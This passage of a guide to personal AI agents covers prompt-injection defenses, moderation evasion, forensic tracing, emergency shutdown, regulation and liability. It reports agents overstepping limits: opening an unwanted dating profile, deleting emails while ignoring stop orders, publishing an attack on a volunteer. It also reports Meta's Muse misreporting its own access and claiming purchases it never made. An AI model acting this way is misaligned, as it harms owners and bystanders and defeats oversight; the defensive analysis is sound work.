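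An agent should not save content from public posts to its memory. OpenClaw's origin labels are meant to prevent this, but they may not always work, because the agent's writing counts as untrusted only until the owner's next message. If the agent reads a post during a shared heartbeat and the owner later asks it to save the day's notes, it's unclear whether the label still applies. The owner can avoid the problem by naming what to save, such as "save the hotel and the dates we chose". Using a separate agent for Moltbook, with its own memory and no access to the owner's accounts, is even safer.

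Zha and Wang propose a stricter rule. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the harness stops it from changing its memory or sending messages until something outside the model has cleared the text. The rule blocked all their attacks on the one harness where they tried it. They also prove that no harmful text can complete the cycle, provided the harness checks every read and labels every piece of text correctly. But an agent that answers email has to read a stranger's text and then send a message, which the rule forbids until the text is cleared. Zha and Wang report no disruption to legitimate work but give no figures.

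**Signed identities.** A harness can sign each message with a secret key, and the recipient can check the signature with a matching public key. This would have exposed the researcher who took the name of Ash's owner. For Discord, Shapira and colleagues suggest the simpler step of putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions. A valid signature doesn't make a message safe, since an attacker may have misled the friend's agent that sent it. Signatures also won't stop one person from using forty accounts to fake agreement unless the platform limits how many identities each person can have.

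**Moderation.** Riegler and Gautam recommended filters for embedded commands, limits on posting and bans for manipulative accounts. By the time of Zenity's test, Moltbook allowed new accounts one post every two hours and suspended accounts that repeated themselves. Zenity got around both measures by using more accounts and varying the text. Limits per owner would be harder to avoid than limits per account. A filter for commands would have missed every post in the heartbeat study, because those posts contained only false claims and no commands.

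An owner can require her agent to show her each public post before it goes out. This does little to protect her own agent, which may already have acted on what it read, but it keeps the agent from passing a harmful instruction to other agents. Reviewing one or two posts a day takes her about a minute.

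## Noticing mistakes, stopping the agent and repairing the damage

Personal agents can also do harm when nobody is attacking them. In February 2026, people reported an agent that created a dating profile its owner didn't want, one that deleted hundreds of emails, and one that published an attack on a volunteer programmer. All three agents had permission to do what they did.

### Three accidents

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student, told his new OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook and other platforms. The agent created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents flirt on their owners' behalf, and began screening potential dates. It arguably followed his instruction, since MoltMatch is another platform. Luo told the news agency AFP that he was looking for love but the profile didn't show who he really was, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

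AFP also found a popular profile with photos of June Chong, a Malaysian model who has no agent and doesn't use dating apps. This was probably deliberate. Andy Chun of Hong Kong Polytechnic University thinks someone linked an agent to a fake X account that used her pictures.

Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. In a post that Willison reproduces, she wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction to wait. It then began moving old emails to the trash. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, describes the agent as ignoring her rule, but if Yue is right about the compaction, the rule was no longer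 in its context window.

The third agent used the name MJ Rathbun and contributed code to scientific software. It proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts, but Scott Shambaugh, one of the project's volunteers, rejected the change. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new contributions and had reserved this task for beginners. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice.

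The agent's operator later came forward anonymously in a statement that Shambaugh published on his blog, The Shamblog. The operator had told the agent to fix bugs, blog frequently and manage its own scheduled jobs. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's SOUL.md included the line "Don't stand down." The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

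| Agent | Instruction | Permission | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo's | Join Moltbook and other platforms | Create accounts for him | Approval before opening a new account |
| Yue's | Suggest deletions, then wait | Run commands that delete mail | A block on deletions, enforced by the harness |
| MJ Rathbun | Fix bugs, blog often, answer comments | Publish on GitHub and its own website | A person who reads posts about other people first |

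Yue's agent needed only read access for the job she gave it. MJ Rathbun's operator took more precautions, running the agent in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts. This protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh.

### Why the agent's own explanation isn't enough

Asking the agent is the easiest way to investigate a mistake, but its answer may be wrong. Meta's Muse suggested a column to Jason Aten, a journalist at Inc., based on his private text messages, which he says he had never let it read. Muse told him it had seen only notifications. Aten then checked his device and found that Muse had been copying messages to Meta's servers and had reached row 187,462 of his message database, according to Channel 24's *Meta Muse отримала доступ до приватних повідомлень без дозволу користувача*. He couldn't tell how many messages it had copied.

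An agent can also report things that never happened. The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal* summarizes a Reuters investigation in which Meta employees described purchases that Muse had reported but not made. Muse also reminded one employee to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she hadn't connected to it. Reuters reproduced this kind of access with Signal's help. On Android, Muse read the messages through a permission to view notifications, which users granted during setup. Meta called the examples isolated and said that in many of them Muse had made up its answers, a problem it said it had fixed.

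The owner should therefore compare the agent's account with several records.

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | Which messages arrived, which tools the agent called and what they returned | What else was in the context window |
| Runtime log | When each run and tool call started and ended | Anything older than about a day |
| History of scheduled jobs | That a timer started the work | Who created the job |
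| Memory files with saved versions | What the agent had noted by a certain date | Whether the model saw the note before it acted |
| Backups of the settings | Roughly which permissions the agent had | Changes between two backups |
| Vendor's audit trail | Actions and approvals that the vendor recorded | Anything the vendor left out |
| Records of the mailbox, bank or website | What happened in the account | Whether the owner or the agent did it |

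The records in the last row are the best check on a false report, because the agent doesn't write them. If Muse reports a purchase but the bank has no record of a payment, the purchase probably didn't happen. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) promises a full record of what Muse has done, what it plans to do and which permissions the owner has approved. An owner can compare that record with the session logs in Muse's file browser, but Meta produces both.

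### Tracing an action to its cause

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis*, examined which traces OpenClaw leaves on a computer. They installed a version from early February on a virtual machine, performed one action at a time and saved a copy of the disk after each. They compared consecutive copies to see which files each action had changed.

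Suppose an owner finds an email to a client that she doesn't remember requesting. Based on their findings, an investigator could trace it like this:

1. Find the tool call in the session transcript. It contains the recipient and the text, and an ID links it to the result, which shows whether the email went out.
2. Go back to the message that started the run. A Telegram message includes the sender's name and user ID. If a scheduled job started the run, the job's history has an entry for that time.
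3. Check whether the transcript belongs to a sub-agent. There, messages labeled "user" come from the main agent, so the investigator has to continue in the main agent's transcript.
4. Look at what the model read before the call, such as notes or web pages, and at any compaction in between.
5. Compare the transcript with the runtime log. A tool call that appears only in the log suggests that someone has altered the transcript.

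The investigator can then decide whether the owner ordered the action, the agent inferred it from an ambiguous order, or the agent acted on its own, though sometimes there isn't enough evidence to tell. Luo's dating profile fits the second case. Yue's deletions are harder to classify because she had explicitly ruled them out. Her transcript could help test her explanation, since OpenClaw marks each compaction in it.

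The transcript also contains tool details and reasoning that the owner may never have seen in the chat. This matters if someone later accuses her of knowing what the agent was doing.

But investigators can't answer some questions from the files. OpenClaw doesn't save the full context window, so they can only estimate what input the model received. The company that runs the model decides how much of the model's reasoning to return, and for Claude and Gemini this is a summary. Gruber and Hilgert also cite research in which models' output often left out what had influenced their answers.

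Repeating the request can't rule out the agent as the cause of the damage either, because the agent may handle the same request differently the second time. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited its heartbeat checklist instead.

The study covers one version of OpenClaw on one operating system. Version 2.0 has since moved sessions into an SQLite database, so an owner may find some of these records in a different place.

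Shambaugh had no access to MJ Rathbun's files and worked from its public activity on GitHub. According to The Shamblog, the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. This continuous activity is good evidence that a program ran the account, but its operator could still have ordered the attack during that time. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without such an order, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

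The transcript could probably have shown whether the operator gave an order. But the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

### A weekly review in ten minutes

| Minutes | Where to look | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Sent mail, calendar, card payments | Anything unfamiliar |
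| 3 | The agent's record of actions | Messages, purchases, deletions and posts, especially those the owner didn't request |
| 1 | Scheduled jobs and heartbeat checklist | Jobs she didn't ask for |
| 2 | Memory and instruction files | Changes since last week |
| 1 | Connected apps and lasting permissions | Access the agent no longer needs |
| 1 | Mailbox search for "welcome" and "verify" | Accounts the agent has opened |

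The owner should check every hard-to-undo action instead of a random sample of all actions. If an agent takes 200 actions in a week and four are wrong, a random sample of ten has a 19% chance of including any of the four.

Saving versions of the instruction files makes changes easy to spot. MJ Rathbun's operator didn't know when the line "Don't stand down" was added to SOUL.md, a file the agent could edit itself. By comparing saved versions every week, the operator could have found the line within a week of its being added.

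Muse owners should also check for apps they never chose to connect, because Facebook, Instagram and Threads connect automatically if the accounts are in the same Accounts Center, according to Meta. British regulators advise users of personal agents to check the agent's memory settings and what it can do without approval, according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*.

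Some findings call for more than ten minutes:

- The agent knows something from an app the owner hasn't connected.
- It reports a purchase or message that doesn't appear in the account.
- Part of the record is missing, or the instruction files have changed without explanation.
- Someone complains about a message the owner never saw.

She should then pause the agent's scheduled work and trace the action. If the agent is still deleting, sending or buying things, she should stop it before investigating.

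### Why a "stop" message may fail

At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked her agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, the last time in capital letters. It kept deleting, and she had to run to her Mac mini to stop it.

An ordinary chat message is input for the model, which may not receive it in time. In OpenClaw, a message sent during a long run can wait in the gateway's queue until the run ends. Once the model receives the message, it still has to interpret it correctly.

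A command that is already running may also continue after the model has stopped. Yue's screenshot shows a note by the agent to keep looping until everything old is gone. If the agent starts such a loop as a shell command, a stop message in the chat won't reach it. Sub-agents and scheduled jobs can continue too. The screenshot doesn't show which of these problems Yue had.

A stop command can skip the queue if the gateway carries it out itself. An owner should find out whether her harness has such a command and test it during a long, harmless job. She also needs a way to shut down the computer when she's away from home, such as remote access from her phone or a smart plug.

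### What to do in an emergency

1. **Stop the process.** Shut down the gateway and any commands it has started. If that takes too long, switch off the computer. This may erase temporary logs, but an agent that is deleting mail can do more damage in the meantime. Make sure the gateway doesn't start again automatically.
2. **Cut network access.** Disconnect the computer from the internet, so that a forgotten process can't reach any accounts. On a rented server, use the hosting company's firewall and leave one connection open for yourself.
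3. **Revoke credentials.** From another device, remove the agent's access in the settings of each service, log out its browser sessions and replace its access keys. Start with the main mailbox, because it can reset other passwords. Changing a password may not cancel access that the service has already granted.
4. **Save the logs.** Copy the whole `.openclaw` folder and the logs in `/tmp/openclaw` before starting the gateway again. In the version that Gruber and Hilgert studied, OpenClaw deleted logs older than 24 hours at startup. The copy will contain logins and private messages, so keep it somewhere safe.
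5. **Restore memory from a clean copy.** Choose one from before the first bad entry, which may be weeks older than the visible damage. Check the instruction files, skills and scheduled jobs as well. Add newer notes by hand after reading them.
6. **Tell the people affected.** Explain what the agent did, which of their data it exposed and what they should do, such as ignore an email or change a password. Write the message yourself. A business may also have to report a leak to a regulator.

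The first three steps should take only a few minutes. If someone has stolen a password or key, revoking it is the most urgent step, because the thief can use it without the agent.

The owner of a cloud agent can't shut down the vendor's computer, but she can disconnect the agent in its app and then remove its access in the settings of her mailbox and other services. Removing access there works even if the app doesn't respond. Muse also has a reset that deletes all of its data. This could also delete evidence of what went wrong, so she should save the audit trail first.

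### Why deleting a file may not undo a change

An agent may have stored a change in several places, so deleting it from one file may not undo it. If the owner removes an unwanted reminder from the heartbeat checklist, a scheduled job may still trigger it. The agent may also pick up the deleted text again from an open conversation, so she should stop the gateway before editing the files and start a new session afterwards.

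Deleting local files also changes nothing on other people's computers. Even if Luo had erased his agent's entire memory, his profile would still have been on MoltMatch. He would have had to delete it there or ask the site to.

Even a public correction may not repair all the damage. The agent MJ Rathbun published an apology but left the attack online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to the attack. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story, but had to retract its article because it included quotes from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. An owner who publishes a correction should therefore remove the original or put the correction at the top of it, and contact anyone who has repeated the claim.

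### Official restrictions and regulators

China's limits on OpenClaw are among the strictest official measures against a personal agent. In March 2026, state bodies and banks received notices warning them not to install it on office devices. Some had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026) adds that the ban covered some employees' personal phones. The details come from unnamed people who knew about the notices, and the rules may have changed since.

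The industry ministry also published security guidelines for OpenClaw through its vulnerability database, and the central bank issued a warning about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. None of these measures was a general ban. Fortune reported that same month that local governments were offering grants to startups building OpenClaw apps.

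British regulators have mostly relied on existing law. On November 16, a group that includes the competition, data protection, financial and communications regulators set out its expectations for companies that launch personal agents. The companies should contact the regulators early, meet the legal requirements before launch and assess later changes to the product, according to The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). An update that lets an agent apply for loans, for example, might require a financial license.

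Muse was an early test of this approach. Besides the changed terms and the voluntary monitoring scheme, the competition authority has said it will examine how Muse works in practice. The data protection regulator wants users and the wider public to be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). The wider public includes people like the sister with the nut allergy. Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026) reports that Meta declined to test Muse in the financial regulator's sandbox, a supervised trial program.

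Ireland's data protection authority got the social network X to stop training AI on information that Grok Bot had collected from its users about other people, according to The Insider.

### Who pays for a mistake

A provider's liability depends largely on the contract and the country. According to El Balad's summary of a Politico comparison, Meta's US terms for Muse limit its liability to $250, except for gross negligence, deliberate misconduct or fraud. The British terms have no such limit and require Meta to use reasonable skill and care. No court has yet decided what reasonable care means for a personal agent.

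If Muse orders the wrong £300 coat for a British owner and she approves the order without noticing the mistake, she may find it harder to blame Meta. British law normally gives buyers extra protection for credit card purchases between £100 and £30,000, but the consumer group Which? has said it isn't yet known whether this applies to purchases through an AI platform, Media Drum World reports. In the United States, Meta says the payment service Link covers free returns on eligible purchases by Muse. This would often solve the problem.

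The law is clearer if a shop's own agent misleads her. Black (2026) explains in *CMA Focus On Agentic AI And Impact On Consumers* that British consumer law applies to a company's AI agents as it does to its staff, and that breaking it can lead to fines of up to 10% of global turnover. The shop is responsible even if another company built the agent.

Moltbook's terms make people solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. These terms are an agreement between Moltbook and its users, so they don't necessarily prevent someone like Shambaugh, who never agreed to them, from making a claim against the platform.

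### Arguments for holding each party liable

The argument for holding the **owner** responsible is that they choose the agent's instructions and accounts, benefit from its work and can turn it off. This argument is strong for MJ Rathbun's operator, who told the agent not to ask and kept it running for six days after the attack. It is weaker for Yue, who gave a clear instruction that the agent lost through a process she couldn't see. But she had also given the agent permission to delete mail, and the harm was to her own inbox. If it had deleted a client's files, the client could reasonably expect her to pay first and then seek compensation from others.

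The **developer** of the harness decides how compaction works, which actions need approval by default and whether "stop" interrupts a run. One improvement can protect every owner, which is a good reason to hold developers liable for careless design. But OpenClaw is a free project that one programmer started as a hobby, and Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) note in *ASTELD* that it had no security response team in early 2026. Full liability might have ended the project, or delayed its release until someone had fixed the worst defaults. A company that sells a finished agent has less reason for an exemption. Britain's Law Commission has proposed treating software as a product, which could make companies liable for some kinds of harm even without proof of carelessness.

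The **model provider** is best placed to train a model not to write personal attacks. Shambaugh believes ChatGPT or Claude would have refused to write such a post if asked through their own websites. But a provider sees only the calls it receives, and MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, so none of them saw everything the agent did. With Muse, Meta supplies the model, the harness and the computer, so the injured person doesn't have to work out which part failed.

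The **platform** can remove a post or profile and may know who opened the account. MoltMatch invited agents to create dating profiles, so it could have asked each person for consent before publishing theirs. It's harder to blame GitHub for the attack on Shambaugh, because the account looked much like any other and a platform can't read every post in advance. Shambaugh wants rules that require agents to be identifiable and traceable to their operators, and platforms to enforce this. Without such rules, holding operators liable does little for a victim who can't identify them.
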